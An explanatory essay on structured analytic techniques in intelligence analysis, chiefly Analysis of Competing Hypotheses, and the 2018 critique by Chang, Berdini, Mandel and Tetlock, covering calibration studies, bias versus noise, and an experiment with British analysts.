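# Structured analytic techniques in intelligence: the critique by Welton Chang, David R. Mandel, Philip Tetlock and colleagues

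## What structured analytic techniques are, and the case for them

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that make an intelligence analyst's reasoning explicit, with the aim of reducing bias and exposing assumptions. The analyst follows prescribed steps, such as listing the possible explanations, stating what each one assumes and rating the evidence against all of them. Without a technique, an analyst reads the reports, forms an impression and writes it up. Intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, teach dozens of these procedures. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) devised in the 1980s. In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David R. Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that nobody had shown that the techniques work.

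Intelligence analysts use what an agency has gathered from spies, satellites, intercepts and the press to write assessments for officials who have to make decisions. In *Analysis*, a chapter of its 2005 report, the presidential commission on the Iraqi weapons failure wrote that analysts tell policymakers "what they know, what they don't know, what they think, and why". *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a set of selections from the textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, distinguishes secrets, which a collector could in principle discover, from mysteries, which concern where events are heading and what leaders intend. Deciding what to think is the hard part of the job, because stolen documents can't settle mysteries and adversaries hide or fake much of the other information analysts need.

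So the product is usually a judgment of probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets the wording for these judgments in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must use one of seven grades of likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent.

Structured analytic techniques are meant to improve the thinking behind analysts' judgments. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the most commonly used ones. In a key assumptions check, analysts write out the assumptions that guide their reading of the evidence and question each one. With indicators, they list in advance the observable events that would signal a change, then review the list periodically. In devil's advocacy,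 an older technique, someone is assigned to build the best case against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The CIA's manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), covers twelve techniques in three families. Diagnostic techniques make an argument more transparent, contrarian techniques challenge it, and imaginative techniques widen the range of outcomes analysts consider.

### How the techniques spread

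Some of these techniques go back half a century. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that William Colby, then director of the CIA, proposed a formal devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 took the agencies by surprise. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) used findings from cognitive psychology to explain why analysts go wrong, and the book became the main source for the techniques that followed. Douglas MacEachin, who wrote the foreword, admitted that many CIA officers were sceptical of such treatises because the models in them too often seemed to have little practical value.

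Two failures made the audience more receptive to the techniques. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reviewers concentrated on how the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had dealt with each other, but RAND argued in a later report, drawing on interviews with analysts, that analysis had been central too. The implications for the techniques were less clear. In *Rethinking "Alternative Analysis" to Address Transnational Threats*, Fishbein and Treverton (2004) considered structured challenges a sound hedge against preconceptions, but one that agencies used only occasionally. They also doubted that the techniques suited terrorism, where there are too many hypotheses and too little solid information, and they wanted a constant habit of suspicion more than a set of tools.

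The mistaken judgment that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction was a clearer argument for the techniques. The commission found that analysts had "a difficult time stating their assumptions up front", explaining their logic, and identifying what they did not know. These are close to the problems that a key assumptions check is meant to address. Artner and colleagues date the growth of the techniques in American agencies to the years after this failure.

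By then, Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished intelligence, which should look at whether a product incorporates alternative analyses where appropriate. Neither section uses the phrase "structured analytic techniques". *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a study of twelve core techniques, nonetheless describes the act as mandating them. That goes further than the text, but the reading is understandable, because Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, used the act's term to cover ACH, the key assumptions check, structured brainstorming, red-team analysis and other tools.

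Intelligence Community Directive 203, which fixes the grades of likelihood, also requires analysts to use techniques against bias without specifying which ones. ODNI first issued it in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015. Analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", and their products must assess plausible alternative hypotheses. In practice, the training schools chose the techniques. By March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency had its own manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), for the basic techniques at the core of its foundation courses for analysts.

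### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for cases of possible deception, and later offered it for any difficult or controversial question. He sets out its eight steps in a chapter of the same name in his book.

1. Identify the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds brainstorm every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges them. There is no correct number, though Heuer thought more than seven might be unmanageable. A hypothesis stays in play until there is positive evidence against it; a mere lack of evidence for it is no reason to drop it.
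2. List the evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions about what an adversary wants and how it usually behaves. They also include absences, such as the preparations for attack that an army has not made.
3. Draw up a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Work along the rows: take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
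4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and move to a separate list any item that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Now work down the columns and draw tentative conclusions, trying to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that carry the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or planted.
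7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why the losing ones lost.
8. Name in advance the future events that would show the judgment to be going wrong.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, because working along the rows shows how much each item discriminates between the hypotheses. His term for this is diagnosticity, and he explained it with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill and poor evidence of which illness it is, since so many illnesses cause one. His sample matrix asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another, so it has no diagnostic value. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are a different matter, since one would expect them more if Iraq were planning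 something. (Heuer invented the evidence for the illustration.)

In the chapter the marks are pluses and minuses, with a double minus for a strong objection. Software in use at the CIA by 2007 turned ratings into numbers and calculated an inconsistency score for each hypothesis. Suppose there are five items of evidence and two hypotheses, on a scale from 2 (very consistent) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (very inconsistent):

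| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |

Only the negative ratings count. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the method prefers B. If the analyst had added up every rating, A would have won by 6 to 0. A and B have one negative rating each, so they would tie if the method ignored how strong those ratings were. The four items that fit A very well do not affect the ranking, a feature that later drew heavy criticism.

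Heuer set the positive ratings aside because an analyst can nearly always compile a long list of facts that agree with a favourite explanation, and most of those facts will agree with its rivals too. No number of such facts can prove the explanation true, but a single item that clearly contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. Heuer took this asymmetry from the scientific method, and he thought people naturally look for confirmation instead and give it more weight when they find it.

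The asymmetry is strict only when a fact rules a hypothesis out, and intelligence evidence seldom does that. Heuer allowed for this. He wrote that the scientific method could not fully apply to intuitive judgment, called the ranking by minuses "only a rough ranking", and insisted that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. For some cases, he also suggested a finer version in which the analyst enters in each cell the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true.

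Heuer's favourite illustration was India's nuclear test of 1998. Shortly before it, the US agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer complained that they had treated an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. In 1995–96 India had done little to hide its preparations for a test, and the Americans spotted them and applied enough pressure to stop it. India therefore had good reason to conceal the next attempt. Heuer argued that an analyst using ACH would have had to list "India will test and will hide the preparations" as a hypothesis, and would then have found it very hard to refute, because it predicts that no preparations will be visible. The logic is good, but Heuer knew the outcome when he chose which hypothesis the analysts would "certainly" have listed. The first step of ACH depends on people who don't know the outcome thinking of the right hypothesis.

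### Why defenders think the steps help

Heuer said analysts ordinarily work by satisficing, a term from decision analysis for taking the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst picks the most likely explanation by intuition, checks whether the evidence supports it, and stops if it does. Heuer granted that this saves time and usually works. But it offers no protection against surprise, and preventing surprise is one of the main purposes of intelligence.

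Jack Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century as an analyst, manager and teacher, wrote an essay on what happens when analysts become fixed on their first answer. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduced it to new readers. The essay discusses October 1973, when CIA analysts could see Egypt and Syria mobilising. They took the movements for exercises or defensive measures because they believed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he was bound to lose, and that he would first need several years to rebuild his air force. Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles, and his government had encouraged the belief about the air force. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, received an assessment that war was unlikely hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. The supervisor of the military analysts later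 recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw X, then not to sound the alarm until they saw Y, then to wait for Z.

Davis thought experts were especially prone to this because they are the most committed to a picture of how things normally go. He did not think warning them helped, and he cited a comparison between cognitive biases and optical illusions, which still fool people who know about them. This is probably the defenders' best argument. If knowing about a bias does not remove it, the remedy has to be something analysts do, preferably on paper, where they can keep track of more than they can in their heads. Heuer believed that few people could keep even three to seven hypotheses in mind while checking each new item against all of them.

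Writing an analysis down also gives analysts a place to state their assumptions. In ACH, an assumption gets its own row, just as a field report does. If the analysts of 1973 had written down "Egypt cannot fight without a new air force", a colleague could have asked about missiles, though the anecdote doesn't show whether anyone would have.

Heuer called the finished matrix an audit trail. Two analysts who disagree can compare their matrices, find the cell where they differ and argue about that. Many CIA users told him they preferred to use ACH this way, and that pointing to the matrix made disputes less personal. He hoped it would change the meetings where agencies agree on a text. Carmen Medina of the CIA had told him that the last thing an author wants to hear at those meetings is a new idea. The matrix can help analysts discuss their disagreements even if ACH does not improve accuracy.

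Heuer claimed that analysis of competing hypotheses does more than leave a good record of an analyst's reasoning. He wrote that no procedure could guarantee a correct answer, but that this one "increases the odds of getting the right answer". He also observed that analysts who use it often become less confident, which he considered a benefit when the evidence is thin. He and Pherson later argued, in a passage that Artner and colleagues quote, that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to correct a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to do so. The support for these claims came from case histories, users' reports and the plausibility of the techniques' design.

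Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock, who published their critique in *Intelligence and National Security* in 2018, wanted a different kind of support. Mandel runs experiments with working analysts. For *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), he gave 43 of them brief instruction in organising statistical information and found that their probability judgments became more coherent, meaning that they conformed better to the rules of probability. In a 2005 book, Tetlock had described two experiments in which developing scenarios, itself a structured technique, made people's predictions less accurate.

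## The 2018 argument: overcorrected bias and neglected noise

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock complained that the techniques lacked testing. This complaint was not very controversial. Artner and colleagues had also concluded in January 2017 that hardly anyone had evaluated the techniques systematically.

The four critics also gave two reasons the techniques might be making analysis worse. Trainers try to correct biases in one direction without first measuring how biased analysts are. And techniques such as ACH split one judgment into dozens of small ones, and this may add more random error than it removes.

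### Biases with an opposite

Many biases are bipolar, meaning they have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and an analyst can cling to a favourite hypothesis for too long or abandon a good one whenever a new report comes in. The best judgment lies between the two errors, so whether pushing an analyst in one direction helps depends on where they started. The critics thought intelligence training ignored this, because instructors warn analysts about overconfidence but hardly mention underconfidence.

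Warning analysts about overconfidence can make their forecasts less accurate if they are already underconfident. Suppose that events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen 85 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. These analysts score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it doesn't, so their expected score is 0.15. If an instructor's warning about overconfidence leads them to say 60 per cent instead, their expected score worsens to 0.19. If they had gone up to 85 per cent, it would have improved to 0.1275.

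The same warning helps a group whose 70 per cent events happen only 55 per cent of the time:

| What the analysts say | Expected score if the events happen 85% of the time | Expected score if the events happen 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (before the warning) | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 60% (after the warning) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| The true frequency | 0.1275 | 0.2475 |

In general, if an analyst assigns probability *f* to events that happen with frequency *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Changing *f* doesn't affect the first term. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it grows equally whether *f* is too high or too low. An instructor who doesn't know *p* can't tell whether analysts should raise or lower *f*.

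Mandel and Tetlock suspected that analysts would respond crudely to general warnings about bias. They drew on research into how people behave when they have to justify their judgments to others. An analyst repeatedly warned about overconfidence may move every probability towards the middle without thinking any harder about the case. They thought warnings about confirmation bias might lead to endless second-guessing.

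Kelly and Mandel later found something similar in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They had 70 Canadian intelligence analysts take a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on judging how sure to be. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and said how confident they were in each answer. They also estimated the populations of 20 cities, giving for each a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the right figure.

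The analysts started out badly overconfident on the ranges, and the course helped a great deal. They started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Their answers to those questions were, if anything, slightly less accurate after the course (76 per cent correct, down from 80), so their confidence must have dropped by even more. The analysts lowered their confidence on both tasks, but if they had become better at sensing what they knew, they would have raised it on the true-or-false questions. Improvement on one task also didn't predict improvement on the other.

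The study had no control group, and a calibration course is not a structured analytic technique, so this is indirect evidence about the techniques. But the course does include a technique that Heuer and Pherson's textbook lists, the premortem, in which people assume that their answer is wrong and explain why. Kelly and Mandel also noticed that they could easily have missed the problem. They hadn't expected the two tasks to produce opposite biases, and if they had used only the ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

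### Which way analysts err

So it matters a lot whether real analysts are overconfident or underconfident. The two largest bodies of evidence point in opposite directions.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports that 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in internal drafts, and managers reviewed them. Two outside experts then determined the outcomes. The forecasts were very good, with an average Brier score of 0.074 and 94 per cent of them on the right side of 50 per cent. They were also underconfident. On average, the stated probabilities were about 7.6 percentage points closer to 50 per cent than the outcomes justified.

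The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The result for harder questions is surprising, because people are usually more overconfident on them. Mandel and Barnes suggested that accountability was the reason. These analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients, and they knew the consequences of a mistake on an important question.

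The two researchers had to leave out forecasts that were too vague to score, which might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they put the ambiguous outcomes back in with partial marks, the average score rose only to 0.090. Treating the forecasts without numbers as fifty-fifty calls gave 0.097. They then extended the work in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, where they translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers. They could code 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts, and these were again well calibrated overall but underconfident. The key judgments, which reports present as most authoritative, did just as well, so easy topics did not explain the good results.

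In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman reached the opposite conclusion about a much larger and more varied group. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries who were studying at four defence colleges and training schools in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official judged the chance that each of thirty to forty statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

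When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they gave it 10 per cent, it was true 32 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" to everything. They had a sense of which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. Almost all of them, 96 per cent, would have scored better by being less certain on every question.

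Friedman also pointed to two smaller studies of American intelligence. Nicholas Miller found that judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

I don't think these results contradict each other, because they measure different things. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions that were often outside their speciality, with nothing at stake, and he presents his data as a measure of intuition. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists who had worked on the question, consulted colleagues and had a manager approve the result. The same person could quite possibly be overconfident in a survey and underconfident in a finished report.

 

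Analysts use structured techniques after forming a first impression and before finishing the report. If they start out overconfident, like Friedman's officials, a technique that makes them less sure is a step in the right direction. But the managers who review the draft may then lower its confidence further, and the report can end up underconfident. The Canadian data don't show that structured techniques caused any of the underconfidence, because Mandel and Barnes did not compare analysts who used them with analysts who did not.

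Friedman's study also includes a one-sided warning that worked. He randomly assigned 689 officials to spend about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the 643 who did not read it. This is evidence against the view that such warnings always backfire, but it is broadly consistent with the 2018 argument because Friedman had measured the bias in earlier groups before he warned the later ones. He also found that officials were especially prone to believe false statements, and recommended that analysts always consider several hypotheses, as in the first step of ACH.

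A defender of the techniques could reply that overconfidence is usually worse than underconfidence in intelligence, as Mandel and Barnes themselves thought. An agency might reasonably accept some underconfidence to avoid another failure like Iraq. But it should then decide how much to accept, because policymakers learn little from forecasts that hedge everything. Mandel and Tetlock complained that agencies had avoided this question. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts by making the probabilities more extreme afterwards, but they advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before doing the same.

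### How splitting a judgment can add noise

Noise is random scatter: two analysts read the same file and reach different answers, or one analyst reads it twice and does. It matters because of a standard identity in statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates are from the right answer on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. In another invented example, the evidence justifies a probability of 60 per cent. Analysts working without a technique say 70 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so their mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125. With a technique, they say 64 per cent on average, but the standard deviation rises to 12 points. An agency that looked only at bias would count this as a success, because the bias has fallen from 10 points to 4, but the mean squared error has risen to 4² + 12²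 = 160.

The critics argued that agencies pay almost no attention to noise, and that the techniques can introduce it at many points. An analyst using ACH has to choose the hypotheses, decide what counts as one item of evidence, and rate every item against every hypothesis, which takes fifty ratings for ten items and five hypotheses. Errors at one stage carry over into the next, and the neat matrix can make the result look more objective than it is.

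A reasonable argument for splitting judgments up is that errors in the parts can cancel out. If 16 ratings each have a standard deviation of 20 points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 5 points. In general, the variance of an average of *n* such ratings is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one rating.

This depends on the errors being independent, and in intelligence they often aren't. Five reports may all come from one fabricator. One wrong assumption about what an adversary wants may affect every row of the matrix. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[1/*n* + ρ(1 − 1/*n*)]. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of the 16 ratings has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points instead of 5, and adding more ratings can't reduce it below about 11.

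The parts also need sensible weights. Because the scored version of ACH ignores positive ratings, it can turn random error into bias. In the five-item matrix in the previous section, hypothesis B beat hypothesis A with a score of −1 against −2, and three of B's ratings were neutral. Suppose that each of those three is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Only the low errors count, so B loses 1.5 points on average and falls behind A, even though nobody has leaned towards A.

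### What does "consistent" mean?

The critics' most concrete example of noise comes from the ratings in the ACH matrix. Analysts rate whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis, but the instructions don't define the word. According to Mandel and Tetlock, an analyst could take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or whether one logically follows from the other.

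The probability of the evidence given the hypothesis can lead to a very different rating from the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose an army calls up its reservists, and the hypothesis is that it is planning an attack. Two analysts agree that there was a 5 per cent chance of an attack beforehand, that an army planning one would call up reservists 90 per cent of the time, and that it would otherwise do so 30 per cent of the time, for exercises. The analyst who rates the first probability uses the 90 per cent figure and enters the top rating, while the analyst who rates the second works out about 14 per cent and enters a low one.

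Mandel and Tetlock thought that many analysts probably make a simpler judgment about how closely the evidence resembles what they would expect from the hypothesis. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, one of the mental shortcuts that debiasing is supposed to guard against. If they are right, analysts using ACH still rely on intuition when they fill in the cells of the matrix.

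This fault looks fixable. Heuer's own finer-grained version of the matrix puts the probability of the evidence in each cell. That settles what a cell means, though analysts could still disagree about the number.

A carefully labelled scale does not guarantee agreement either. Under the Admiralty code, a report gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its information. Mandel asked analysts to turn pairs of these grades into a probability that the information was accurate. Their answers were unreliable when the two grades conflicted, as when a trusted source passes on an implausible story, and the analysts agreed less as the gap between the grades widened.

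The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* reports similar evidence from Marcoci and colleagues, who found that individual raters applied the official American tradecraft standards to intelligence products unreliably. A dependable rating took a group of at least three. This suggests that an analyst filling in a matrix alone may be unreliable too, and that combining several people's ratings could help by cancelling out some of the noise.

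None of this establishes that ACH is noisier than ordinary analysis. An analyst who reads the file and forms an overall impression also makes noisy judgments, but doesn't write them down. Finding out which is noisier requires giving the same case to analysts with and without the technique and comparing how much their judgments vary. The critics argued in 2018 that agencies had not done this. They had good evidence that tests were missing, but only plausible reasons to fear that the techniques do more harm than good. Mandel and Tetlock hedged accordingly, writing that the common view that a technique must be better than nothing is "probably" wrong.

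### What the critics wanted agencies to do

The critics objected to untested structured methods, and other scientists had already recommended structured methods with a better record. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) called for every analyst to have a basic familiarity with behavioural and social science methods that structure a problem and reduce its ambiguity, because researchers had rigorously evaluated those methods.

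Mandel and Tetlock wanted agencies to bring in competing ideas from outside scientists and test them in experiments or forecasting tournaments, using several kinds of tasks and measures of quality. Independent groups should do the testing, because researchers get attached to their own ideas too. Agencies should then try the most promising methods on real work. A method that does well in testing might still fail in practice, and someone should then find out whether the problem was the method or how the agency introduced it.

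Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report such a test in *Developing expert political judgment*. Over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they tested a training module designed to reduce bias. The questions had definite answers, so the researchers could score each forecaster's probabilities. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1.

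Mandel and Tetlock also wanted agencies to track the accuracy of their own products. RAND had suggested a different check, which was to review finished reports periodically and see whether the techniques helped them meet the official quality standards. A report can meet those standards by stating its assumptions and considering alternatives, and still be wrong. By tracking accuracy, an agency would also learn which way its analysts err, and so which way to correct them.

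They argued that the research would be cheap compared with the mistakes it might prevent. If a bad judgment can cost a trillion dollars, a $10 million programme pays for itself by reducing the chance of one such mistake by 1 in 100,000. Mandel had already begun to run experiments of this kind on ACH.

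## What experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses found

Mandel did not expect ACH to make analysts more accurate, because he thought its scoring rule was a poor way to draw conclusions from evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami set out the objections in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) before reporting their experiment.

The main objection is that the rule ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the odds between hypotheses A and B after a piece of evidence E:

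P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E|A) / P(E|B)

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose a report is 90 per cent likely to turn up if A is true and 45 per cent likely if B is true. The report doubles the odds of A over B, and three independent reports like it multiply those odds by eight. An analyst using ACH could reasonably rate each report as highly consistent with A and neutral for B, and then none of them would affect the scores.

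P(A) / P(B) is the odds before the evidence came in. Analysts can often estimate it from base rates (how common each possibility is in general), but ACH doesn't require them to.

Mandel and his co-authors also suspected that Heuer's preference for opposing evidence rests on a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper's argument was about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. But "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about one case, and supporting evidence can make it more probable.

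The coarse ratings can also lead analysts who agree about the evidence to different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count weakly against A and three count more strongly against B. All of them give A five ratings of −1, for a score of −5. They differ only in how strong an objection must be to get a −2. The first gives B three ratings of −2 and prefers A, by −5 to −6. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which makes a tie. The third gives B three ratings of −1, for a score of −3, and prefers B.

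### The test with British analysts

A rule that is flawed in theory might still help people who would reason even worse without it. To test this, Mandel and his co-authors recruited 50 analysts training at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to take the ACH course first and then follow the method's eight steps on a test problem. The other half took the course after the experiment and could approach the problem however they liked.

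The problem concerned a man captured in a fictional region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda but only 10 per cent of the Acanda. The analysts estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe, then the probabilities that he was from a friendly tribe and from a hostile one.

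With these frequencies, the researchers could calculate the right answers from Bayes's theorem. The third column below gives the result of the same calculation if all four tribes are equally common:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability if tribes were equally common | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

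The calculation assumes that the characteristics are independent within each tribe, so an employed Conda is as likely as any other Conda to come from a large family. The problem didn't state this, but the researchers found no sign that the analysts assumed anything else. The problem was also hard for anyone who neglected base rates, because the other evidence points slightly towards the Acanda, the rarest tribe.

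The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. The error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .14; if ACH made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14 per cent of the time). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from an advantage of 0.02 for ACH to a disadvantage of 0.11. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that ACH didn't help much on this problem, but it doesn't establish that ACH did harm.

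Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have had an average error of 0.33, but answering "25 per cent" for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13, much lower than the typical analyst's.

Much of the error came from analysts giving probabilities that were too high in total. The four tribes covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have summed to 1. They summed to 1.77 on average in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their totals were close to 1. This is the unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of an event more total probability than the event itself.

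Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, later described the ACH group as "less coherent and marginally less accurate", which is a stronger claim than the direct comparisons support. The difference between the two totals had a p-value of .13, and a second test, which compared the tribes' probabilities with those for "friendly" and "hostile", had a p-value of .08. Both differences favoured the control group, but with 25 people in each group, neither is reliable.

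Mandel and his co-authors also found that ACH made no real difference to how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, which a defender might say is its purpose, rather than putting numbers on them. The correlation between the analysts' ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking averaged .29 with ACH and .24 without it.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each piece of evidence was. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each characteristic actually improved the chance of a correct identification. The average correlation was .68 in the ACH group and only .17 in the control group. Heuer hoped that working along the rows of the matrix would have this effect. But the ACH users who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly, whereas in the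 control group the better raters gave better probabilities. Mandel and his co-authors had not predicted this and wanted someone to replicate it. They guessed that ACH helps people assess each item of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also coded the analysts' written workings step by step in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. These are the same 50 people, so the results are a closer look at the same experiment rather than a second test.

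| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

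The ACH users were more thorough in several of the ways their instructors wanted. But most ignored the base rates, which determined the correct answer, and nine reached a conclusion that their own matrix did not support.

Most of the 25 analysts trained in ACH also ignored the scoring rule that Mandel objected to. Only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. So the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, and the scoring rule can't fully explain their poor results. Uneven use of the rating scale may have contributed, since only one ACH user applied it consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine controls whose consistency the researchers could judge.

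Fourteen members of the control group drew the same kind of matrix that ACH uses, without any training in it. The control group's instructions also asked members to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Those steps are a fair part of what ACH is meant to encourage, so the instructions may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

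The experiment has other limits. The analysts had only 14 months' experience on average, and with groups this small, the researchers had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The problem also supplied a complete list of hypotheses, exact frequencies and a prisoner who had taken truth serum, which real analysts never get. Mandel and his co-authors replied that they saw no reason why ACH should help with murky problems if it didn't help with a neat one. This reply isn't decisive, because ACH is supposed to help people think of hypotheses and keep track of more evidence than they can remember, and this problem gave them the hypotheses and fitted all the evidence on a page.

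### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and his co-authors had more success with statistical corrections, which an agency can apply after the analysts have finished. One is coherentization, which changes a person's probabilities just enough to make them obey the rules of probability.

Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These sum to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. The method finds the set of probabilities that sums to 1 and is closest to the original, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Subtracting 0.2 from one tribe's probability gives a distance of 0.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives a distance of √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, the smallest possible. The corrected probabilities are therefore 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

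This correction cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH users more, because more of their error came from probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and it left a difference of only 0.01 between the groups. Simple arithmetic can therefore undo most of whatever harm ACH did to accuracy. Dividing each probability by the total, which is even easier, reduced the error slightly further, to 0.13.

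The second correction, aggregation, averages probabilities across analysts. Averaging the coherentized probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below its original level. Averaging those of only three analysts achieved most of the gain. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help, although it had in earlier research.

The 61 per cent reduction in error is less impressive than it looks, because averaging random answers reduced their error by a comparable amount. Random answers average out to about 25 per cent for each tribe, which happens to be a decent answer on this problem but would have been a terrible one if the evidence had pointed overwhelmingly to one tribe. The analysts' average did contain some knowledge, though. Its error was lower than the 0.13 that anyone could get by answering 25 per cent throughout, and its ranking of the tribes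 improved as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers.

### Other people, other problems

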